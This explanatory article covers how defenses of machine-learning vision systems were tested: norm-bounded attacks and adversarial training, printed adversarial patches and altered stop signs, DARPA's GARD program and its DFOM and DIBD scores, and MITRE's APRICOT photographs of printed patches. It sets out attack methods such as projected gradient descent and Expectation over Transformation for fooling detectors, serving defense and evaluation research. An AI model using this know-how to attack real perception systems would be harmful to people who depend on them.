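# DARPA's GARD program, the Armory testbed and the APRICOT dataset: testing AI defenses against realistic attacks

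## How robustness was measured before 2019

GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) was a research program of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The program, which DARPA announced in February 2019, studied how to defend machine-learning systems against people who try to make them err. Armory, software for running attacks against defended models, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed attack patterns, were part of the same effort. The way researchers tested defenses before then helps explain why these resources were needed.

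Most of that earlier testing concerned image classifiers, which take a whole picture and return a label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each label. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a good classifier mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers called such inputs adversarial examples. The term properly covers any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) insisted on that broad sense in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, because much of the literature had come to use the term only for a small change to a picture that the model had labelled correctly.

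### The norm-bounded test

The narrower sense has an exact form. Write a picture $x$ as a list of brightness values and the attacked picture $x'$ as another list of the same length. The attack counts only if

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The left side is the largest change to any single value in the list, and $\varepsilon$ is a limit fixed in advance. A measure of size like this is called a norm, so a change that stays within the limit is called a "norm-bounded perturbation". Other norms count how many values changed or add up the squares of the changes.

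If the limit is 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, an attacker may change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 to anything from 0 to 11. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The attacker may change all of them at once, but none by more than 8. This allows faint noise over the whole picture but rules out a black sticker on a white wall, which would change the values it covers by far more than 8.

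A limit on the change is only part of a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. An attack is targeted if it has to produce one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. A white-box attacker knows everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers set in training). A black-box attacker without this access must either send the model pictures and see what labels it returns, or try a transfer attack, which is built on a different model in the hope that it will also work on this one.

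Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that one white-box method, projected gradient descent, was about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients. The method needs the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss, which gives for every brightness value the direction of change that makes the answer worse still. Each step moves every value a fixed distance in that direction and then pulls back any value that has left the permitted range:

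$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\theta$ is the weights, $y$ is the true label and $\Pi$ pulls values back within the limit. With a step size of 2 and a limit of 8, a value that starts at 120 and increases at every step reaches 128 at the fourth step and can go no higher.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. At each round the developer attacks the current model, then trains it on the attacked pictures with their correct labels. In symbols, the developer looks for weights that solve

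$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where the inner maximum is the attack, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pictures, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with ordinary training reached 95.2% accuracy. After adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 8$, Mądry and colleagues measured 87.3% on clean pictures and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, a result they themselves called far from satisfactory. The attacker's knowledge mattered a good deal. A seven-step attack computed on the network itself left 50.0% accuracy, while the same attack computed on an independently trained copy left 64.2%.

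Scores of this kind are meant to reflect the worst permitted change, but an attack program may not find that change, so a poor search makes a poor defense look good. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defenses that later attacks had shown to be weaker than first reported. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed or optimized against the defense being tested. For example, if a defense blurs every picture first, the attacker optimizes the pattern with the blur in place. The reasoning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) implies that a defense should be trusted only after serious adaptive attacks have failed, because the claim being tested is that no attack works.

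All these attacks target a trained model. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data to control the errors the model will make later. A backdoor is a poisoning attack that causes an error only when the input contains a trigger pattern. The norm-bounded test does not measure robustness to either.

### Why researchers chose the bound, and the case against it

The bound takes one line to state, gradient methods can search inside it, and two laboratories that use the same pictures and the same $\varepsilon$ can compare a single number. It also makes labeling easier. Scoring a model on an altered picture requires the right label for that picture, and if the alteration is small enough, the original label still applies and nobody has to check it.

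In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton found well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random picture from the data and may change it only within the bound. Many of those papers gave security as their motive, but Gilmer's group objected that nobody had identified an attacker who works under these limits. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need an undetectable change and found no compelling example. A spammer writes the message from scratch, and someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or add a border because viewers will tolerate it.

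The usual example in the literature was a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it. A vandal who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which works in any light and from any angle and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. A more technical complaint was that the norm is a poor stand-in for human perception. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible to a person, but for most photographs it is a large change in any of the usual norms.

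They also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against a model by Mądry and colleagues that nobody had yet broken within its stated limit. They altered the background of each picture freely but left the digit alone. A person could still read the digits, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. Even a straight line drawn at random across the picture fooled the model, after a median of six tries and with no access to its internals.

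That does not refute the defense, which was not claimed to withstand large changes. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, an attack paper should keep to the defense's stated threat model, and the background attack falls outside it. The experiment does show that, in this case, success inside the bound gave no protection outside it.

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy, who had done much to establish the bound on perturbation size, intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would generalize. Mądry and colleagues likewise called robustness against well-defined classes of attack a stepping stone. An attacker who can make any change can also make a small one, so a model that fails the small test is unlikely to pass a harder one. Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2018 critique, which includes a footnote giving his view that work on small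 perturbations remains useful basic research. But the best defenses by 2018 optimized the measure directly, and Gilmer and colleagues judged that they did not seem to generalize to other threat models.

The minimal-test argument has another gap, because it assumes an attacker who can edit pixels. Someone who paints a sign cannot set individual brightness values inside a car's computer. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, objected that pixel attacks are often too powerful because they bypass the shadows, lighting and sensor noise that affect images of real objects. A norm-bounded attacker can therefore make only smaller changes than a real one, but can control pixels that a real one cannot. Neither a good score nor a bad one is enough to show whether a system is safe in the street.

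The measure remained in use despite the criticism. In July 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers* proposed using ensembles of minimum-norm attacks to evaluate robustness.

### Printed patterns and altered signs

Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had already printed pictures altered to fool classifiers and photographed them with a phone, and classifiers still mislabelled the photographs. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a moving car views a sign from many distances and angles. They printed plain and altered stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran the photographs through YOLO, an object detector (a model that finds the objects in a picture and draws a box around each). At 0.5 metres YOLO detected 65% of the plain signs and 29% of those altered by an iterative gradient attack. At 1.5 metres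 the attack made almost no difference, with YOLO detecting 28% of the plain signs and 27% of the altered ones.

The evidence was weaker than the paper's title suggested. YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs at the longer distance, and nobody had optimized the patterns to work from different views. In one test, with a pattern made against a classifier, the attack grew stronger with distance. The experiment does support the claim that a pattern made for one view tends to work only near that view. The paper left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

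For classifiers the answer came quickly, and it was yes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the changes of view into the optimization itself, a method they named Expectation over Transformation:

$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

$T$ is a range of possible views with random rotations, shifts, scales and lighting, and $t$ is one view drawn from it. $P(y^* \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label $y^*$ under that view. The last term penalizes visible difference from the original, weighted by $\lambda$. At every step the attack algorithm draws new views and adjusts the pattern to do well on average, so a pattern that works from only one angle scores badly. For solid objects, each view is a full 3D rendering.

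The best-known example was a 3D-printed turtle designed to be classified as a rifle. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82, something else incorrect in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as espresso succeeded in 59 of 100. Fooling the classifier from a wider range of views required larger changes to the object, which were harder to keep invisible.

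In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues dropped the requirement that an attack be invisible. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one region of a scene and optimized to make a model err. They used the same kind of expectation but also averaged over random pictures and positions, so that one patch would work in any scene. In one test, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but when a printed sticker of the patch was placed beside the banana, it returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimized the patch on five classifiers, including this one. The patch had some effect on a phone app whose internals they could not access, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They considered the attack worth studying because many systems run with no person checking the input, and a passer-by who notices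 the sticker may take it for art.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues altered a real stop sign with black and white stickers shaped to resemble graffiti. They optimized the stickers over photographs of real signs and synthetic changes, and penalized colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The classifier labelled the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. However, the team had built the classifier and had full access to it, and the pictures were already cropped to the sign, so the classifier did not have to find it in a street scene. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the altered signs had no such effect when Lu's group tried them on the leading detectors of the day.

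### Object detectors as targets

Detectors need a different kind of score because they return any number of boxes, each with a label and a confidence. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes agree by dividing the area of their overlap by the total area they cover. If two equal squares are offset sideways by half their width, the overlap is half a square, the total area is one and a half squares, and the IoU is one third. Under a common rule, a detection counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

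Mean average precision (mAP) builds on that rule. For each class of object, the evaluator sorts the detections by confidence and works down the list, tracking precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). The average precision for the class is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean over all classes. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a successful attack lowers it.

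By December 2017 the doubters, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, had changed their minds. Their paper *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) reported physical objects that misled two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, though the patterns had to be large. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) then presented a targeted attack on Faster R-CNN. This detector first proposes many regions that may contain something and then classifies each, so a single stop sign can fall inside several overlapping regions, and the attack has to cause a misclassification in all of them. Chen's team averaged the attack's loss over the proposed regions and combined this with Expectation over Transformation. They altered only the red of the sign, not the white letters, so that a person could still read it.

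Chen and colleagues photographed the printed signs indoors from 5 to 40 feet and at angles up to 60 degrees. They counted an attack as successful only when the target label had the highest confidence of all detections. One sign made the detector report a person 87% of the time. The attack was again white-box, and they left open whether a black-box version would work.

These percentages can't be compared with one another, because each team made its own signs, chose its own distances and attacked a model of its choosing. Eykholt and colleagues wrote that the field had no standard way to evaluate a physical attack, and they proposed one, a laboratory test followed by a drive-by test. DARPA also used the altered stop sign as the example in its announcement of GARD, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where it criticized existing defenses for covering only attacks defined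 in advance.

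## 2019: what DARPA's GARD program asked for

The February 6, 2019 announcement, with its altered stop sign, summarized the plan for the public. DARPA published the full version on February 12 in solicitation HR001119S0026, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), which told universities and companies what research the agency wanted to pay for and how it would judge the results. Applicants had until April 11 to send proposals, and DARPA told them to budget for a December 1 start.

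### The diagnosis

DARPA described an arms race in which researchers answered each new defense with an attack that got past it. In a January 24 notice reported by MeriTalk, the agency had called the field "increasingly pessimistic" because building a working defense was starting to look much harder than inventing an attack. It repeated the phrase in the solicitation and mentioned theoretical work suggesting that attacks on deep neural networks are inevitable.

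DARPA viewed adversarial training most favorably, because it should hold against any attack program that stays within the bound, including programs nobody has written yet. But the method was slow, and it protected a model only in one predetermined metric, such as a single norm. Most other defenses worked only against particular attacks, which the agency attributed to a lack of theory. It also criticized the usual tests for relying on simplistic measures that had little to do with security. Gilmer and colleagues had made much the same criticism of the tests the year before.

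The program had three objectives: a theory of what makes a machine-learning system defensible, defense algorithms that work against broad categories of attack, and a framework for testing those algorithms in realistic scenarios. The framework was meant to show which defense works best in a particular situation with the resources available. Research aimed solely at one specific attack did not qualify for funding.

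In DARPA's announcement, program manager Hava Siegelmann offered the immune system as a model because it remembers an attack and responds better the next time. Under the solicitation, applicants could borrow from biology, but DARPA would judge their methods only by how well they defended a system.

### Scenarios in place of a single bound

A GARD scenario consists of a specific threat model and limits on what the attacker and the defender may use. It requires the evaluator to state the purpose of the test. An example in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which appeared the same month, helps explain why this is needed. Protecting a particular spam detector against senders who cannot see inside it requires a very different test from finding out how badly a self-driving car's vision could fail in the worst case.

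DARPA listed eleven factors that its evaluators could combine, several of which concern the attacker's knowledge. There would be white-box attackers, black-box attackers who can query the system, and "blind" attackers who cannot query it and so have to rely on transfer attacks. DARPA considered the blind case important and neglected, because hiding the model alone does not protect against it.

Attacks could be digital or physical. Most earlier research had altered images already inside the computer. DARPA called physical changes, such as stickers on a street sign, "of prime importance to real systems" because they bypass any defense that protects only the data inside the computer. For instance, software that checks image files for tampering would find nothing wrong with a genuine photograph of an altered sign. Attacks could come during training, as data poisoning, or at inference time, when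 the finished model is in use. Each defense team could work on either or both.

Every team had to defend models for still images and also models for sound, video or both. The agency thought much of the earlier work on images used datasets too simple to be informative, so it asked for collections on the scale of ImageNet, which has over a million labelled photographs. Ordinary colour pictures would be enough at first, with depth or infrared images to follow. The first sound tests would include telling apart 20 speakers who shared a language and accent. According to DARPA, no one had yet published a physical attack on an audio system or a defense against one.

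DARPA also asked for an account of the time and computation each algorithm used, because published attacks often assumed unlimited resources and some defenses would have to work in real time. The models under attack would include classifiers, models that detect and locate objects, and models that make predictions.

Three levels of knowledge, two points of entry, two times of attack and three kinds of sensor make 36 combinations, even without counting differences in cost or the model's task. No program could test them all carefully, so the choice of scenarios would strongly affect which defenses looked good, and it mattered who made that choice.

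### Defense teams, a testbed team and a government evaluator

DARPA expected to fund several teams for theory and defenses but only one for the testbed, the software in which evaluators would run every defense. To avoid conflicts of interest and keep the results objective, an organization chosen for defense work could not receive any part of the testbed award. A separate government evaluator would design the scenarios and run the evaluations, and DARPA was not seeking applications for that role in this solicitation.

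This was a change from the usual arrangement, in which the inventors of a defense also chose the attacks to try on it. Gilmer's count of 18 defenses that turned out weaker than first reported shows why outside testing was attractive. The separation was limited, though, because defense teams could join the discussion of which scenarios to use and would have ample notice before each evaluation. They needed some notice, since training a model on a new kind of data takes time. But a team that knows the coming attack can also tune its defense to that attack, and the agency had complained about over-specialized defenses.

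Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams, with Intel as prime contractor in a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. A University of Maryland team received $3.1 million, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, and aimed in part to prove mathematically that certain attacks could not defeat its systems. Such a proof is stronger than any test, but it covers only the attacks it specifies, so it does not by itself provide the breadth the program wanted. DARPA (2021) credited Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research with the Armory evaluation testbed and its accompanying tools and data.

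DARPA planned a 48-month program in three phases. Phase 1 would last 12 months and use one sensor at a time, such as a single camera. Phase 2 would last 18 months and add several sensors of the same kind, combinations of attacks, and backdoors. Phase 3 would also last 18 months, mixing kinds of sensor, such as sound with video, and including defenses that adapt or actively collect more data. DARPA planned reviews about twice a year, with the main evaluation near the end of each phase.

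GARD planned to make the attacker more capable over time, with black-box attacks in Phase 2 and white-box attacks in Phase 3. The target scores also rose, so teams had to recover more of the accuracy lost to stronger attacks.

### Two scores for a defense

Both headline scores come from four measurements of accuracy. $N$ is the accuracy of the system with no attack, and $P$ is its accuracy under attack with no defense. $M$ is its accuracy under attack with the new defense, and $B$ is the same with a baseline defense, an existing method that serves for comparison. DARPA defined the scores as

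$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad\qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the attack's damage that the defense undoes. It is 0 if the defense does nothing and 1 if accuracy returns to its level before the attack. Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) divides the accuracy the new defense recovers by the accuracy the baseline recovers, so a score above 1 means the new defense is better.

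Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with no attack and 10% of the time under attack. A baseline defense raises its accuracy under attack to 30%, and a new defense raises it to 50%. The attack lowers accuracy by 0.80 and the new defense recovers 0.40, so DFOM is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5. The baseline recovers 0.20, so DIBD is 0.40/0.20, or 2.

The solicitation set minimum values that a defense had to exceed in each phase. The table also gives DFOM divided by DIBD for each pair of goals.

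| Phase | Images: DFOM / DIBD | Ratio | Sound and video: DFOM / DIBD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.23 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.35 | 0.7 / 10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.95 / 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 / 100 | 0.0095 |

The defense in the example passes Phase 1 for images. It fails Phase 2 because its DFOM is too low and its DIBD only equals the minimum. To pass Phase 3, it would need more than 86% accuracy under attack, within four points of the accuracy of a system not under attack. This was an ambitious goal, since DARPA had just mentioned that attacks might be inevitable.

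The ratio is informative because the new defense cancels out of it:

$$\frac{\text{DFOM}}{\text{DIBD}} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}\cdot\frac{B-P}{M-P} = \frac{B-P}{N-P}$$

Dividing DFOM by DIBD gives the share of the damage that the baseline recovers. In the example, the baseline recovers 0.20 out of 0.80, or a quarter, which matches 0.5 divided by 2. This relationship also limits DIBD, because DFOM cannot exceed 1 unless the defended model does better under attack than the undefended model does without one. If the baseline recovers a tenth of the damage, a perfect defense gets a DIBD of only 10.

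A DIBD above 100, the final goal for sound and video, is therefore possible only if the baseline recovers less than 1% of the damage. In the example, the baseline would have to raise accuracy from 10% to less than 10.8%. The most likely explanation is that the agency expected existing defenses for sound and video to be nearly useless, which fits its remarks on how little work had been done on them. But if anyone had later published a mediocre audio defense and the testbed team had adopted it as the baseline, the goal would have become impossible to meet.

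Something similar could happen with images. DARPA gave the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues as an example of a baseline. On CIFAR-10, that method kept 45.8% accuracy under attack, against 95.2% for an ordinary network with no attack. If the attack reduces the ordinary network's accuracy to zero, the baseline recovers 48% of the lost accuracy and DIBD cannot exceed about 2.1, which is below the final image goal of 3. A defense could reach that goal only against attacks that adversarial training handles much worse than the ones it was built for.

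### How a weak test distorts the scores

If an attack does little damage, DFOM depends on tiny differences in accuracy. If a weak attack lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 88% and a defense raises it to 89%, DFOM is 0.5, the same as in the example above, although the defense has recovered one percentage point instead of 40. DARPA did warn about weak attacks, but in connection with a simpler quantity, $N-M$, which is the accuracy still missing with the defense in place. DFOM divides by the damage, which only partly corrects for the problem.

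Later results indicate the size of the effect. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports tests of an object detector on scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, using mAP instead of accuracy. The detector scored 0.90 without an attack. One attack lowered this to 0.81, and a defense brought it back to 0.89, for a DFOM of about 0.89. A stronger attack lowered the score to 0.50, and the defense raised it to 0.57, for a DFOM of about 0.18. The defense may suit the first attack better, but testing it against only that attack would have made it look close to perfect.

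An attack can also be strong against the undefended model but weak against the defense, because nobody has adapted it to the defense. Armory's developers recorded a classifier's accuracy falling from 93% to 6% under one attack. They then used attack pictures computed on the undefended model to test a baseline defense, JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from a picture. In a test like this, $P$ is sound but the defended score is too high. If the 50% in the worked example had come from such a test, and an adaptive attack lowered it to 20%, DFOM would drop from 0.5 to 0.125.

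Testing the new defense too easily inflates its DIBD, while testing the baseline too easily lowers it. A weak baseline can also inflate the score without limit, and the score is meaningless if the baseline doesn't help at all. Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* reports such a baseline on a later GARD dataset of scenes with digitally inserted patches. One attack produced the result the attacker wanted in 99% of cases, with or without the baseline defense. If accuracy is the share of cases where the attack failed, $B$ equals $P$, and calculating DIBD means dividing by zero. Another attack succeeded in 56% of cases without the baseline and 61% with it, so $B$ is below $P$ and any new defense that helps at all gets a negative score.

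DARPA preferred DIBD for comparing a defense across scenarios, reasoning that a consistent baseline accounts for how hard each scenario is to defend. The comparison works only when the baseline recovers a fair share of the damage. When it recovers almost nothing, DFOM is the safer measure, provided the attack was serious.

The statistical rule for passing was loosely worded. Both scores vary with the sample of inputs, so the agency wanted histograms and required the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the values obtained. Read literally, that lets a defense pass if it reaches the target on only its best tenth of samples. The agency probably meant that nine samples in ten should reach it.

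Neither formula includes the harm a defense does when there is no attack, and adversarial training had lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean pictures by about eight points. DARPA planned to consider other measures alongside the two scores, including false alarms, the number of queries or poisoned samples an attack needs, computing time and energy use. A defense could meet its numerical goal and still need too much computation to be practical.

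### What the program left out

DARPA restricted the program to published attacks and told the funded teams not to develop novel ones to advance their research. The testbed team would add attacks as they appeared in the literature and could adapt them to a scenario, for example to physical conditions. If too few published attacks existed to support a project, the government would negotiate a change to the work.

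The restriction partly conflicts with the case for adaptive attacks, since an attack built to defeat a new defense is to some degree a new attack. The two are compatible if the rule is read as allowing an evaluator to run a published method, such as projected gradient descent, with the defense in place, which changes the target but not the method. But some defenses fail only when an attacker invents a new approach, and the rule gave the funded teams little room for that. A good score would show that a defense had survived the known attacks in the testbed, which is weaker evidence than surviving a determined attempt to break it.

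The other major exclusion was military use. Attacks on military or other government systems were out of scope, as were extensions to military datasets. The scenarios would not emulate any specific operational Defense Department system, and sensors particular to the department were not a focus. DARPA said this was because GARD was a basic research program on the characteristics and limits of machine-learning methods, and its scenarios would concentrate on general factors that matter to the robustness of real systems.

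This choice also made openness easier. The agency expected to place no restrictions on publication, but reserved the right to restrict research likely to disclose how military systems perform. Bruce Draper, a later manager of the program, told DARPA's news service in 2021 that GARD was following the example of cryptography, where letting outsiders try to break the technology had improved it. The drawback was that a good GARD score would not directly show how a defense performs on a weapon's sensors or a military drone's video. DARPA later made the battlefield the explicit subject of a different program, with the solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025).

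DARPA promised that at least one scenario in every phase would take place in the physical world. The others could be digital or use virtual simulations, as preparation for physical tests. Over three phases, this guaranteed only three physical scenarios, although DARPA also wrote that many scenarios would have physical inputs. It did not specify whether a physical test needed a live camera or could use stored photographs of a printed pattern. Stored photographs are easy to share and give every team the same test, but the pattern in them is fixed, so an evaluator cannot optimize it again for each new defense.

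## 2019–2020: APRICOT, printed patches photographed in public places

In the summer of 2019, a few months before GARD's research teams were due to start, twenty volunteers photographed printed adversarial patches in public places for MITRE, a non-profit research organization that works for the US government. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) presented the pictures as the first public dataset of physical adversarial patches in everyday surroundings. The name stands for Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText.

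The APRICOT photographs gave researchers a shared test, which earlier physical attacks had lacked. Braunegg's team wanted to measure how dangerous patches are outside the laboratory and help others develop defenses.

### Making the patches

Most earlier physical attacks on object detectors had tried to hide a real object or change its label. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, covered a stop sign with a printed poster, and YOLO failed to recognize the sign in 72.5% of the video frames they recorded outdoors. APRICOT's patches instead make a detector report an object that is not there. Eykholt's group had also tried this, with stickers meant to make a detector report a stop sign, but called the results preliminary.

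Hiding a sign means suppressing it in every overlapping box, while creating a false object takes only one box that passes the detector's confidence threshold. Braunegg and colleagues argued that false objects can be just as dangerous as missing ones. A self-driving car might stop suddenly or swerve to avoid a printed pattern on the road that it detects as a car, and a bystander would see the pattern without understanding why the car reacted to it.

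The team adapted the code for ShapeShifter, the stop-sign attack by Chen and colleagues, removing the restrictions that had kept the pattern to the shape and colour of a sign. They pasted each patch into random photographs from COCO, a large public collection with labels for 80 kinds of everyday object. They then optimized the patch for 500 steps with Expectation over Transformation, varying its position, rotating it to any angle and scaling it to fill between 5% and 50% of the image. They did not penalize patches for being conspicuous.

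MITRE made 60 patches, one for every combination of ten target classes, two shapes (circle and square) and three detectors. The targets were apple, backpack, bottle, cat, clock, laptop, microwave, person, potted plant and suitcase. The detectors were Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet, all trained on COCO. SSD and RetinaNet predict their boxes in a single pass, unlike Faster R-CNN. The team printed the patches on matte card, each 10 inches wide.

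### Taking the photographs

Each volunteer received three patches at random and photographed them with a phone in at least five public places, indoors and outdoors, from various distances and angles. The resulting 1,011 photographs each show exactly one patch, and each patch appears in 10 to 42 of them. The patch generally fills about 2% of the picture.

Three annotators later judged the camera angle of each photograph by eye, because nobody had measured it at the time. They put 39.1% of the photographs in the "near head-on" group (under 5 degrees), 59.5% in "angled" (5 to 45 degrees) and 1.5% in "severely angled" (over 45 degrees). All three agreed on about 70% of the photographs. The card was bent in about a quarter of them.

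Giving the photographers so much freedom made the photographs naturally varied but the results harder to interpret. Twenty people had three patches each, which accounts for all 60, so only one person photographed each patch. If one patch fooled a detector more often than another, its pattern may have been stronger, or its photographer may have stood closer. Photographs of the same patch also tend to come from a few locations, so they provide less information than the same number of independent trials.

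The photographs also included conditions that the patches were not optimized for. A typical patch filled 2% of the picture, less than half the smallest size used in the optimization. Most of the photographs show the card at an angle, but the random placements used in the optimization did not include the slanting distortion this causes.

MITRE assigned six patches, with 138 photographs, to a development set that researchers could use to adjust their methods. The other 54 patches, with 873 photographs, formed a test set, and no photographer contributed to both. The team provided no training set because collecting enough physical examples would have cost too much.

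### Counting a fooling event

To score the attacks, Braunegg and colleagues defined a "fooling event" as a detection that meets three conditions:

- the detector's confidence is above 0.30;
- the detected box and the box around the patch have an IoU of at least 0.10;
- the detected box is no more than twice as large as the box around the patch.

A fooling event is targeted if the detector also reports the class the patch was made for. The untargeted score counts fooling events with any reported class. Since every photograph contains one patch, the fooling rate is the share of photographs with at least one such event.

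Suppose the box around the patch measures 100 by 100 pixels. A detected box of 30 by 30 pixels inside it covers 9% of its area and does not count, while one of 32 by 32 pixels covers just over 10% and does. A box of 140 by 140 pixels centred on the patch also counts, because it has slightly less than twice the first box's area, but one of 150 by 150 pixels is too large.

The team set the IoU limit low because the patches sometimes produced many small detections, each covering only part of the pattern. Raising the limit to 0.50 lowered the rates only slightly, since a larger detection usually accompanied the small ones. The team also needed a size limit because the photographs had no labels for ordinary objects. Without it, a correct detection of a bench with a patch lying on it could have counted as a fooling event. Even with the limit, a correct detection of a real backpack could still count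 as one if a patch of about the same size was leaning against it.

Braunegg's team described a confidence of 0.30 as the standard threshold for these detectors. Chen and colleagues had given the same software's default as 0.50, and had lowered it to 0.30 to make their test harder for the attacker. A lower threshold makes it harder to hide a sign, because even a weak detection of the sign counts against the attack. APRICOT's patches are meant to make the detector report a false object, so a lower threshold helps the attacker by counting even weak detections as successes.

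### Digital and photographed results

Before photographing the patches, the team tested them digitally by inserting each one into 15 COCO images at sizes from 5% to 25% of the image. They then ran the same detectors on the photographs. The table lists the fooling rate in the digital test first, then the rate in the photographs.

| Patches made for | Score | Tested on Faster R-CNN | Tested on SSD | Tested on RetinaNet |
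|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Targeted | 0.50 → 0.17 | 0.04 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.05 |
| | Untargeted | 0.89 → 0.43 | 0.64 → 0.15 | 0.84 → 0.34 |
| SSD | Targeted | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.07 → 0.04 |
| | Untargeted | 0.71 → 0.39 | 0.70 → 0.20 | 0.67 → 0.30 |
| RetinaNet | Targeted | 0.14 → 0.01 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.39 → 0.03 |
| | Untargeted | 0.72 → 0.33 | 0.62 → 0.15 | 0.78 → 0.29 |

Patches made for Faster R-CNN caused the intended error on that detector in half of the digital pictures but only 17% of the photographs. Counting any wrong label raises those rates to 89% and 43%. Across all 1,011 photographs, patches caused their intended detector to report the target about 9% of the time, even though the attacker had full access to that detector.

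Patches usually worked less well on detectors they weren't made for. Those made for Faster R-CNN or RetinaNet almost never made SSD report the target in a photograph. The exception was patches made for SSD, which fooled Faster R-CNN as intended in 14% of photographs, more often than they fooled SSD itself. This was also higher than their 8% in the digital test, which Braunegg's team had regarded as an upper limit for the printed patches.

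"APRICOT: A Dataset of Physical Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection" concluded that fooling a detector in uncontrolled surroundings is difficult, especially without access to the model. It also found that the digital and printed results agreed enough for an attacker to develop a patch digitally and have some confidence that it would work in print.

### How patch size affects the comparison

The patches were much smaller in the photographs, and the team's breakdown by size suggests that this explains much of the fall in their effectiveness. Taken alone, the overall rates suggest that printing and photographing a patch removes most of its strength.

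Braunegg and colleagues called a patch small if it filled less than 10% of the picture, medium if it filled 10% to 20%, and large if it filled more. Of the 344 photographs of Faster R-CNN patches, 333 show a small patch, compared with 100 of the 300 digital pictures. Among small patches, the targeted rate on Faster R-CNN was higher in the photographs (15%) than in the digital pictures (7%), but the untargeted rate was lower in the photographs (41%, compared with 80%).

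One way to allow for size is to take the digital rate for each size group and weight it by the number of photographs in that group. For the targeted score of Faster R-CNN patches on their own detector, this gives

$$\frac{333 \times 0.07 + 9 \times 0.64 + 2 \times 0.83}{344} \approx 0.09$$

If printing and photography made no difference within a size group, the rate in the photographs should have been about 9%. The next table repeats the calculation for each detector and the patches made for it.

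| Detector | Score | Digital rate | Digital rate at the photographs' mix of sizes | Rate in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Targeted | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| SSD | Targeted | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| RetinaNet | Targeted | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Faster R-CNN | Untargeted | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| SSD | Untargeted | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| RetinaNet | Untargeted | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

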